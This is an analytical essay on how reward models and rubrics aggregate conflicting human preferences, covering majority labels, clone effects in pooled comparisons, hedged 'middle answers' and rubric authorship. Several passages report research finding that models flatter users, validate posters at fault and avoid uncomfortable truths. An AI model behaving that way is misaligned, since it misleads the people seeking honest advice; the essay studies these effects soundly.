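Keeping only the winning response would do less harm if the reward model still recorded that the vote was close. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 2024-generation reward models did this. They used two datasets of general requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people had judged most pairs of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

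The researchers checked whether a reward model gives closer scores to two responses when people are divided about them. Their measure can be read as the probability that the rewards are closer together for a randomly chosen pair of responses that strongly divided people than for a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary reward models, which predict one number per response, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so they were as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones, or slightly more so.

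On MultiPref, training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's made the model no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. It made the model less confident in general, lowering its average predicted support for the preferred response from 79 to 67 percent on pairs where raters agreed. The test pairs were new to the model, so it had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree about them.

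A model judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the pairs on which raters agreed and 76.0 percent of those on which they strongly disagreed. It still picked a winner in 42.6 percent of the pairs that most raters had called a tie.

The most common cause of these disagreements was how long a response should be. Other causes included formatting and unclear requests, and most of the disagreements were not about ethics. Moral conflict might be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than a difference in taste about length.

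Researchers have only partly repeated the test since. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained new reward models on four datasets with divided votes, including those two. Models trained on the share of votes gave smaller score gaps between responses than models trained on the majority's choice, as the theory predicts. The results for one model trained on MultiPref show how majority labels can help and hurt performance on two public tests. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so lower is better.

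| Training labels | Accuracy, RewardBench | Accuracy, PPE-P | Brier score, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Majority choice | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |

Majority labels improved accuracy on the first test but made the model less accurate and more overconfident on the second. However, Fang and colleagues compared the size of the gaps under two kinds of training and did not compare divided pairs with agreed ones. Their models were also small (at most 8 billion parameters) and came from the Llama 3 family, which Zhang and colleagues had also used.

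*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports results for a larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters. The model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.246 across 500 pairs, but at only 0.108 across the 65 percent of pairs on which people disagreed most. The model predicted people's views less well when they were divided, but these correlations don't measure how decisive it was. So the 2024 finding still hasn't been directly retested on a current, large, ordinary reward model.

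Hate speech classifiers may have the same problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels to overconfidence on posts near the line between hateful and merely offensive. The paper only hypothesizes that this extends to reward models. With three raters per post, it also can't distinguish a real minority view from one person's misreading.

### Whether deployed models follow the majority

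If training moved models towards majority views, one might expect trained models to side with most people on contested questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a question with no agreed answer. The models, none of them recent, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

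When one patient was better placed on every attribute, over 90 percent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In scenarios designed to divide people, most models often chose a different patient from the one most people chose. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

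The models also varied much less than people did. Across 14 simpler scenarios, 17 percent of human choices went against the most common answer, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent for the models. The models' figures must be relative to each model's own most common answer, because Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently favoured patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people, and its figure was still only 6 percent. A model can therefore answer as uniformly as it would under a strict majority rule and still disagree with the human majority.

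Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reanalysed human choices between pairs of characters in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. They fitted several rankings to the choices instead of one, and estimated how much of the data each ranking explains.

| Pattern in the human choices | Share of comparisons |
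|---|---|
| Protects children and pregnant women | 59% |
| Protects doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status | 26% |
| A smaller third pattern | 15% |

A single average ranking would hide the second pattern, although it accounts for a quarter of the comparisons. These are shares of comparisons, not people, so one person may have contributed to more than one pattern. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check that the patterns correspond to real outlooks.

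They then gave language models the same kind of choice. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, followed one ranking throughout, which resembled the dominant human pattern (correlation 0.68) and showed no trace of the status-based pattern. Training on majority votes might produce this result. But Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, matched neither of the two main human patterns, and the two Gemma models' overall rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06). Most of the other models tested mixed several rankings.

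Neither comparison shows how training on ratings affects a model. The people who chose between patients or characters were not the raters whose judgments trained these models, and most of those raters may have held a different view. Gemma 4 could have learned the dominant pattern from text before any rater saw its responses. Developers also train models to follow written policies, which could make their answers differ from popular opinion. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on ratings from a known group.

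Dickerson and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they trained four open models to reproduce 132 people's choices between kidney patients. They used 30 decisions from each person and kept 10 back as a test. The best model's accuracy on the test decisions rose from 58 to 77 percent. If a model has no information about who made a decision, it scores highest by always predicting the more common choice, so this kind of training favours the majority answer. However, the models were trained by direct imitation, without a reward model, and the task was a choice between two patients rather than written advice.

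In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin. Before training, none of the models chose this option. After training, they chose it fairly often, but rarely in the cases where people had. In more than 60 percent of the cases where a model flipped a coin, the person had picked a patient, and the models picked a patient in over 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

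## The inoffensive middle as the target

A middle answer is a response that every rater finds tolerable but none ranks first or would call wise. In the loan example, the advice to set a gentle limit and keep talking was a middle answer, yet it came first under both mean ratings and pooled comparisons.

Whether a response is a middle answer depends on how raters judge it, not on its wording. Counting hedges can't identify middle answers, because a reply full of "perhaps" and "you might" can be one rater's favourite and a confident-sounding one can leave every rater lukewarm. A developer would have to ask raters separately whether a response is acceptable and whether it is wise, because a single overall score merges the two questions.

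Some other kinds of response are easy to mistake for a middle answer. The table shows what each might look like when someone asks whether to lend money to their father, who has never repaid a loan.

| Kind of response | Example | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Middle answer | Set a gentle limit and keep talking | – |
| Real compromise | Refuse the money but pay one of his bills directly | It serves both aims through a definite step, and some raters may call it wise |
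| Honest uncertainty | Lend it only if you could manage without ever getting it back | It names the missing fact and explains how the advice depends on it |
| Refusal to advise | Decline to discuss family money | It gives no help with the decision |

The gentle limit is vaguer than the offer to pay a bill. It leaves open how much to lend and what to do when he asks again, so neither group of raters finds much to object to or much to use. Refusals are seldom middle answers, because they divide people. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about responses that declined a request because it was unsafe or beyond the model's ability.

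### Dislike that grows with distance

Suppose every reply about the loan lies on a line from −1 (lend the money because he is family) to +1 (refuse). The ideal reply is at +1 for 55 percent of raters and at −1 for the other 45 percent. Each rater marks a reply down more the farther it is from their ideal, and the developer wants the position x that is marked down least on average.

If dislike is the square of distance, the average is

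0.55(1 − x)² + 0.45(1 + x)²

This is lowest at x = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, very near the middle. If dislike is proportional to distance, the average is

0.55(1 − x) + 0.45(1 + x) = 1 − 0.1x

This falls as x rises toward +1, the majority's ideal, so the best reply is at +1. A step away from +1 increases each majority rater's dislike by exactly as much as it reduces each minority rater's, and there are more majority raters. Under squared dislike, the first steps away from +1 barely increase the majority's dislike and greatly reduce the minority's.

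More generally, if dislike is distance raised to a power p greater than 1, the best position satisfies

(1 + x) / (1 − x) = (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/(p − 1))

| Dislike grows as | Best position |
|---|---|
| Square root of distance | +1 |
| Distance | +1 |
| Distance to the power 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Distance to the power 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Distance squared | 0.10 |
| Distance cubed | 0.05 |

A reply in the middle scores best only if raters' dislike of a reply grows faster than its distance from the one they prefer, and dislike has to grow much faster before the best-scoring reply is close to the centre.

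The ratings in the loan example had this property. Raters gave 9 points to their favourite, 6 to the gentle limit and 2 to the advice they opposed. If the gentle limit lies halfway between the other two, they took off 3 points for the first half of the distance and 4 for the second. If they had taken off 3.5 for each half, the gentle limit would have averaged 5.5, and the advice to refuse would have won with 5.85.

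How steeply real raters' dislike grows as advice moves away from their ideal is an open question. Rating scales may flatten the increase, because a rater who has given the lowest mark to a bad reply can't go lower for a worse one. That flattening would favour the majority's ideal over the middle. Paired choices don't record how strongly a rater dislikes a reply, so a middle answer needs some other advantage to win when comparisons are pooled.

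A developer may also favour the middle on purpose. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, but a rule that multiplies raters' benefits instead of adding them ranks the first response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Some people would choose such a rule because it protects whoever does worst. It would reward a middle answer even if raters' dislike grew only in proportion to an answer's distance from the one they prefer.

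### Bland candidates in the comparison pool

A response's score in pooled comparisons depends on the other responses in the pool. Suppose the pool holds the advice to refuse (A), the advice to help (B), the gentle limit (M) and k platitudes, such as the reply that only the person asking can decide. A share q of raters rank A first and B last, and the rest do the opposite. Everyone ranks M second and the platitudes just below it.

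A has k + 2 opponents and wins a share q of its comparisons with each, so its expected number of wins is q(k + 2). M wins 1 − q against A, q against B and 1 against each platitude, which adds up to k + 1. A therefore beats M only if

q > (k + 1) / (k + 2)

With no platitudes, A needs the support of more than half of the raters to win. This threshold rises to more than two thirds with one platitude, four fifths with three and nine tenths with eight. The platitudes cannot win, but they raise the threshold because every rater prefers M to them, while the raters who oppose refusing prefer them to A.

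Adding other candidates has different effects. The table adds one at a time to the original loan example, which has one platitude and 55 percent of raters in favour of refusing. It assumes that raters split evenly between a response and a good paraphrase of it.

| Candidate added | A's expected wins | M's expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Another platitude | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| A good paraphrase of M | 2.20 | 2.50 |
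| A good paraphrase of A | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| A clumsy version of A | 2.65 | 2.45 |

Adding a clumsy version of A, which everyone ranks just below A, is enough to put A first. A response benefits most from having similar but worse rivals. If the model that writes the candidates produces many weak, noncommittal replies and few weak but decisive ones, the middle has an advantage before any rater judges the pool.

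Voting theorists have long studied a closely related problem involving clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks alike relative to all the others. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding one never changes the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the Borda count "badly violates independence of clones" and that near-identical candidates may be quite common among chatbot responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reason is that a model's output tends to cluster around a few ideas, so one piece of advice turns up in many paraphrases. The number of paraphrases then depends as much on how the developer sampled the responses as on what people want.

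Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward learning has this weakness even when the data perfectly reflect raters' preferences. Adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the fitted rewards. They illustrated the problem by using GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After they added near-copies, descriptions about art received the highest average reward. The case study shows that the effect can occur, but its raters were simulated, and they say it doesn't indicate how common near-duplicates are in practice.

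The remedy Procaccia and colleagues propose is to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In one of their examples, three responses have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added, the copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. Together they weigh only a little more than the original did alone, and the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues proved that rewards fitted with these weights are stable when near-copies are added.

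This remedy would only partly help in the loan example. If the platitudes are near-copies of one another and together get the same weight as each of A, B and M, A again needs a two-thirds majority, however many platitudes there are. A majority of 55 percent would still lose to the gentle limit. The weights also depend on a measure of similarity, so somebody has to decide when two responses count as close.

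Even without duplicates, pooled counts favour whatever no group strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues cite a classic criticism of this tendency, which they credit to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's book on voting, that broad, lukewarm acceptance can give bland options an advantage over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Broad acceptance may be what a committee needs when choosing its chair, but someone who asks for advice has a decision to make, and a reply that nobody objects to may not help them make it.

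### Conflicting demands that cancel out

Raters who disagree about what the person should do may still agree about how an adviser should sound. Suppose everyone likes warmth, and everyone cares five times as much about substance. With s for how firmly a reply urges refusal and w for its warmth, 55 percent of raters score it 5s + w and 45 percent score it −5s + w. The average is

(0.55 − 0.45) × 5s + w = 0.5s + w

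Warmth now counts twice as much as substance, because the demands about substance have nearly cancelled out.

The distortion is greater with paired choices. Raters who care this much about substance almost always pick the reply on their own side, so two replies that differ by one unit of s split the raters about 55 to 45. If the replies differ by one unit of w, about 73 percent choose the warmer one under the Bradley–Terry model. The corresponding gaps in fitted reward are about 0.2 and 1.0, so warmth counts about five times as much as substance, the reverse of what every rater wants.

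Training on such rewards need not produce a middle answer. If the model usually advised refusing before training, it may keep doing so in a kinder tone. Strong optimization can also amplify the small difference in reward for substance. At an optimization strength of 20, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the majority's advice by about 55. Cancellation therefore matters most when optimization is weak or raters are split almost evenly.

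Public data on raters' preferences fit this account. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets of paired responses. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They did not differ significantly from the rejected ones in whether they went beyond coping or reflection to suggest steps that would change the user's situation, or in whether they challenged the user's assumptions. The paper classes validation and indirectness as expression and the other two features as substance.

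Cancellation is only one possible explanation. Raters might also not have cared about those aspects of substance. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per rater isn't enough to tell whether a population is indifferent between two responses or evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild assumptions, two are enough. A researcher could therefore check whether individual raters consistently favour challenging replies or consistently reject them.

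Raters who agree about substance may also respond more readily to manner. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much various errors lowered raters' overall scores and found that factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less than other faults did. The researchers suspect that a first impression of a response affects how raters judge particular errors. Such impressions would favour polished responses even among raters who share the same standards.

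Length fits the account less well. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters favour longer responses overall, but they also found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Training could therefore lengthen a model's advice because most raters prefer more detail, even though the rest find it tiresome.

### Hedging in models' advice

Models hedge more than people do. Cheng and colleagues compared how humans and eight older models replied to 3,027 requests for personal advice.

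| Share of replies that | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| use indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| offer emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| suggest only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| accept the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

One user described a partner who seemed to lie about everything and had stolen their medication. A human adviser said to end the relationship. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and listed steps to consider, such as communicating openly and encouraging professional help. Few raters would object to that list, but it doesn't address whether the user should leave.

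The share of indirect replies ranged from 55 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 98 percent for GPT-4o. Such a wide range would be surprising if conflict among raters inevitably produced hedging, though the developers may have used different raters and training methods.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, criticises how Cheng and colleagues scored replies. Their method records whether a feature is present, so any warmth counts towards sycophancy. In one experiment, replies written to be as cold as possible passed Cheng and colleagues' test, but most failed the *FIGS* standard for appropriate validation. The 87 percent figure likewise measures how often models hedged, not how often they should have been more direct.

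Some of the behaviour Cheng and colleagues measured is also far from neutral. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, 40 percent of the models' free-form replies acknowledged no wrongdoing. A reply that takes the user's side isn't a compromise between two groups of raters, and one group may find it intolerable.

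Models can hedge and still make a definite choice. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often began their answers to moral dilemmas with qualifications, such as that these dilemmas have no universally accepted solution, that the model had no personal preferences, or that context might change the judgment. They also described the familiar controversies before choosing. Mistral's model sometimes refused to choose, though it explained the logic of each alternative. Some of the dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, are famous, so some of the caution may come from familiar textbook summaries. Dickerson and colleagues found that models expressed indecision about kidney allocation far less often than people did.

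Developers can also train for neutrality directly. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) treats a neutral answer as the goal of training, not a side effect of conflicting ratings. Its raters agreed closely on which answers were neutral, and individual raters matched the panel's average verdict about 91 percent of the time. People who disagree about an issue may still agree on whether an answer takes sides. A deployed model's neutral reply may result from a developer's choice to train for neutrality, in which case it is not evidence of how training combined raters' views.

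No published experiment appears to have trained a model on conflicting ratings of advice and then asked the same raters whether the new responses were wise. No study seems to have compared how often one model gives middle answers in its advice before and after preference training. The nearest evidence is the editing experiment by Kumar and colleagues, in which a reply revised to satisfy as many raters' requests as possible came last.

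Researchers could run the missing experiment by recruiting raters with two known standards and collecting both ratings and paired choices from them. They could then train one copy of a model on each kind of data and ask the raters which of the copies' responses they find acceptable and which they find wise. Adding platitudes to the pool of training responses should push the copy trained on paired choices towards the middle but leave the copy trained on ratings largely unaffected, since a platitude doesn't change another response's mean rating. If conflicting demands cancel out, both copies should become warmer while their recommendations change little.

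### Questions that models avoid

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two questions, mostly from Quora, and each model had to answer the one it picked. All 20 tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment or a recommendation of a product or service, and they favoured requests to explain a concept or fix a problem.

In a larger set of 514 questions, the researchers estimated the effect of particular features while holding others constant. One feature was an "uncomfortable truth", meaning the person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer. A high level of this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. With that gap, a model would choose the uncomfortable question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven.

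Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. They suggest that the flattery that models learned from training on human feedback may have taken a less obvious form, so that models now avoid unwelcome truths instead of openly praising users. A model that learned to give middle answers might well avoid such questions too. But the researchers can't identify the cause, because they had no access to the models from before this training. The avoidance could have come from the models' initial training text, raters' preferences or developers' written policies. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences they found.

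The labels are another weakness. Models labeled which questions contained an uncomfortable truth, and the main results used each model's own labels. Across all the features, the 20 models' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, below the level usually considered acceptable. The models might also have been avoiding something that tends to accompany the labeled feature rather than the feature itself. Their reluctance to recommend products suggests that they may avoid committing themselves in general, not just on moral questions.

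The study measured which question a model chose to answer, not whether its answers were evasive. A model that passes over a hard question when an easier one is available may still give frank advice when the hard question is the only one.

### When restraint or compromise is wiser

An adviser who can't see the user's life has reason to be careful. The model has only the child's account of the father and no way to get the father's own. It also answers many people who describe similar situations, so a firm rule that suits most of them will harm some. Even a blunt adviser might soften the wording, since research cited by Cheng and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to follow polite advice.

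Their results also show that firmer advice isn't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers asked models for direct advice, "even if critical", on the forum posts about disputes, six of the eight models improved on the main measure of performance, which focuses on detecting posters at fault. The table averages those six models' one-word verdicts, using the forum's judgment as the standard.

| | Ordinary request | Request for direct advice |
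|---|---|---|
| Posters at fault whom models cleared | 48% | 26% |
| Posters not at fault whom models blamed | 23% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 64% |

The request made the models harsher. They blamed twice as many people whom the forum had cleared, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The forum's verdict is only the top comment on each post, so it is a rough standard. Still, a developer who removed the models' reluctance to blame people would have made them wrongly clear fewer people but wrongly blame more.

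This kind of restraint supports admitting uncertainty more than giving the middle answer. An adviser who doesn't know whether the user can afford to lose the money can say so and explain what follows in each case. Advice to set a gentle limit hides the fact that the adviser doesn't know.

The stronger defence is that the best answer sometimes does lie between two positions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would choose a compromise when they had the option. The researchers collected 307 dilemmas, about half of them human conflicts adapted from film plots and half situations an AI system might face. Each began with two opposed options, and the researchers added a compromise and a reframed option. The compromise had to preserve a central aim of each side through a concrete decision rule. The reframed option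 changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in somebody the original options left out.

Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the most common choice as the human answer.

| Human answer | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Compromise | 36% |
| Reframed option | 25% |
| Either of the two original options | 39% |

Compromise won more often than the average original option, so a rule that always picked one side would often miss the answer people liked best. In an experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022) on dilemmas about war, 71 percent of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once.

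These compromises were some people's first choice, so they were not middle answers. The study therefore supports the offer to pay one of the father's bills more than the advice to set a gentle limit. It doesn't show how widely people endorsed the winning options. With five judges and four options, two votes can win, and participants said which option they would choose, not whether it was wise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have favoured compromise.

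Models seem able to write real compromises. Experts scored compromises by people and by three models on how clearly they specified the trade-off. GPT-5 scored 88.5 out of 100 and the human writers 57.8. However, GPT-5's compromises did worse than the other two models' when judges compared them for feasibility, so a clearly specified trade-off may still be hard to carry out.

Model judges might favour compromise more than people do. The 15 models in the study chose the compromise in 52 percent of dilemmas when GPT-5 had written the two added options, and in 26 percent when people had written them. Human participants chose it in 38 and 35 percent, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. If the gap is real, a developer who uses models both to write and to judge advice could push a model towards compromise even where human raters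 would not.

When someone's safety was at stake in the film dilemmas, people also no longer favored compromise and rarely chose either added option. A user who asks whether to go home to a violent partner may need a definite answer, and a compromise between going and staying away could put them in danger.

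## The rubric author's view as the target

A developer can use a rubric to avoid both the majority view and the middle answer. Someone writes down in advance what a good response must contain, and training favours responses that satisfy the list.

The usual score is a weighted sum. For a request x and a response y, Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

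Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric's author has already chosen the criteria and weights, so the judge supplies only the values of cⱼ.

Many rubrics also list faults. In the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats as standard, a fault subtracts its weight, and a total below zero counts as zero. Mahmoud and colleagues instead credit a response for every fault it avoids. Suppose a rubric for the loan request has 7 points for merits and a 3-point fault for insulting the father. A reply that earns one of the 7 points and doesn't insult him scores 1/7 (0.14) by the first method and 4/10 (0.40) by the second. Both methods rank the responses to any one request in the same order, except that the first gives zero to every response whose faults outweigh its merits, so optimizing the score does not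 favor any of these over the others.

### Two authors and one loan

Suppose each side in the loan example writes a rubric. Author 1 wants to protect the person from being used, and author 2 puts family duty first.

| Author 1's criteria | Points | Author 2's criteria | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the unpaid loans | 3 | Weighs the duty to a parent | 3 |
| Advises refusing | 3 | Suggests a way to help him | 3 |
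| Is warm | 1 | Is warm | 1 |

The next table shows the scores of five warm responses under each rubric and under a merged rubric that contains all the criteria but counts warmth once.

| Response | Author 1 | Author 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse, because he never repaid the earlier loans | 7/7 | 1/7 | 7/13 |
| B: lend him the money, because you owe your father help | 1/7 | 7/7 | 7/13 |
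| M: set a gentle limit and keep talking | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/13 |
| Refuse because of the unpaid loans, but pay one of his bills because he is your father | 7/7 | 7/7 | 13/13 |
| Refuse because of the unpaid loans, and lend him the money because he is your father | 7/7 | 7/7 | 13/13 |

Two graders who use author 1's rubric could agree on every criterion for every response, with a kappa of 1, even if one of them thinks it heartless to refuse a father. The data would not show their disagreement about the advice, because author 1 had already settled that question when writing the rubric. Training would then follow author 1's view. In the idealised training formula, with an optimization strength of 5, A's lead of 6/7 over B multiplies the odds of A against B by about 73, whether 45 percent of raters prefer B or 90 percent do.

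A developer who wants both standards to count might use the merged rubric. A and B then tie, and the gentle limit scores lowest, so merging favours a response that contains something for everybody over the middle answer. The offer to pay a bill does this sensibly and earns all 13 points. The last response also earns 13, although nobody could follow its advice. A criterion against contradictory recommendations would separate the two, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem.

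If the developer joined the two lists without removing the duplicate, warmth would count twice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation happens to satisfy three overlapping criteria.

### Agreement once the criteria are fixed

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) measured how much of graders' agreement comes from decisions someone made earlier, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Six configurations of two language models answered the questions and graded one another's answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between judges 0.2 percent. Lin then removed the rubric piece by piece on twelve of the questions.

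| What the judges could see | ICC for a single judge |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The detailed criteria added nothing measurable once the judges had the official answer. Without that answer, the judges agreed less and marked more generously. An examination board has the authority to decide the answer to a physics question, but nobody has that authority over the loan, so if judges agree closely about it, somebody probably gave them an answer to compare with.

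Raters can also agree on a total score while disagreeing about its parts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to score six essays by school pupils and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher. Two formal criteria, spelling and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 44.7 percent of that gap. The pupils' essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on natural phrasing and both creativity criteria, but the raters agreed only weakly on those criteria. The intraclass correlation for the raters' average scores was 0.821 on the total and 0.231 on natural phrasing.

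That rubric gives half its points to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the national framework it draws on. The models stayed ahead under the other weightings that Park and Han tried, so here the author's weights affected only the size of their lead. The comparison used only six pupils' essays, so it is weak evidence about pupils in general.

The wish for agreement may influence which criteria an author keeps. Rao and Callison-Burch found disagreement on 27.9 percent of judgments about criteria that call for critical analysis, and on 21.5 percent for criteria that only check whether a response mentions something. An author who deletes the criteria that graders disagree on will therefore tend to delete the ones that need judgment. The benchmark that tests whether models comfort people instead of helping them reached its very high agreement partly because it does not score the overall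 quality of the advice.

Judges can interpret the same criterion differently, and whoever chooses the sample essays that illustrate it helps set the standard. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three sample essays to the instructions for scoring word choice. On one essay task, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while a Llama model's fell from 0.55 to 0.51, as measured by Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges order pairs of essays.

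### Philosophers' criteria for moral dilemmas

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, applies rubrics to moral reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In somewhat more than half of the dilemmas, a model advises a person, such as a user who asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a gesture of care. In the rest, the model has to act on its own.

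Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every rubric and could add or change criteria, and the research team then checked it. On 100 dilemmas, two experts independently judged whether responses from three models met the criteria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75.

That kappa, like the physicians' agreement in HealthBench, measures only how consistently experts apply the criteria. The review is weak evidence that another expert would have written similar criteria, because a reviewer who starts from a colleague's list will probably keep most of it. A stricter test would have two experts independently write rubrics for the same dilemma, then score the same responses with both.

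Chiu and colleagues anticipate the objection that a rubric will favour its author's conclusion. They designed the criteria to assess reasoning, so that a good argument for either side could score well, and tested this on 30 dilemmas with two possible actions each. Six experts argued for a randomly chosen action in about 500 words, and five others argued for the opposite one. The first set averaged 0.53 and the second 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

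This test could miss biased rubrics. The groups were assigned sides at random, so the biases of individual rubrics would tend to cancel out in the averages. Suppose author 1 wrote the rubric for one loan dilemma and author 2 for another, and the first group argued for refusal in both. Its arguments would score 7/7 and 1/7, the second group's would score 1/7 and 7/7, and both groups would average 4/7. To detect this bias, the researchers would need to compare the gap between the two arguments within each dilemma with the gap between two good arguments for the same side.

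The specialists' careful arguments averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This is partly because 500 words leave little room for the 23 criteria of an average rubric. But one philosopher's good argument also seems to omit much of what another considers important.

Eighty-three percent of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A panel recruited elsewhere might give more weight to what an adult child owes a parent.

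A rubric author can penalise a compromise answer that pooled comparisons may reward. Chiu and colleagues often found that the reasoning of Claude models was a detached analysis that ended by recommending a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning met only 32 percent of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5 mini. These scores are for the models' reasoning, and the replies a user would see may differ.

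### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed this benchmark and concluded that its rubrics made models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed the considerations that bear on a dilemma, whereas the models had written open-ended answers, which seldom include every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by three leading models captured 83 to 89 percent of the content of the human rubrics, while their open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72 percent.

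Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' rubric, a ratio of 2.26. They chose the dilemmas on which the philosophers' rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the ratio may be higher on other dilemmas.

| Kind of consideration | Only in human rubrics | Only in model rubrics |
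|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Awareness of uncertainty and limits | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |

Their last finding concerns the wording of the criteria. The benchmark's own instructions require each criterion to reflect what most good responses would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 percent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

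The overlap of 83 to 89 percent is some evidence that a rubric's list of considerations doesn't depend heavily on who writes it. But rubrics by four small models captured nearly as much, and one by Mistral 7B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (85.7 against 83.6 percent). Either the considerations in a dilemma are easy to list or the matching, which a model judge did, was lenient. For the unique considerations, Zhu and Lazar combined a model judge with a measure of textual similarity. They acknowledge that the measure is insensitive to moral content and that the judge may match imprecisely.

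Two rubric authors who list the same considerations could also weight them differently and so rank A and B in opposite orders. For example, most people who disagree about the loan know that the father hasn't repaid it and that he is family.

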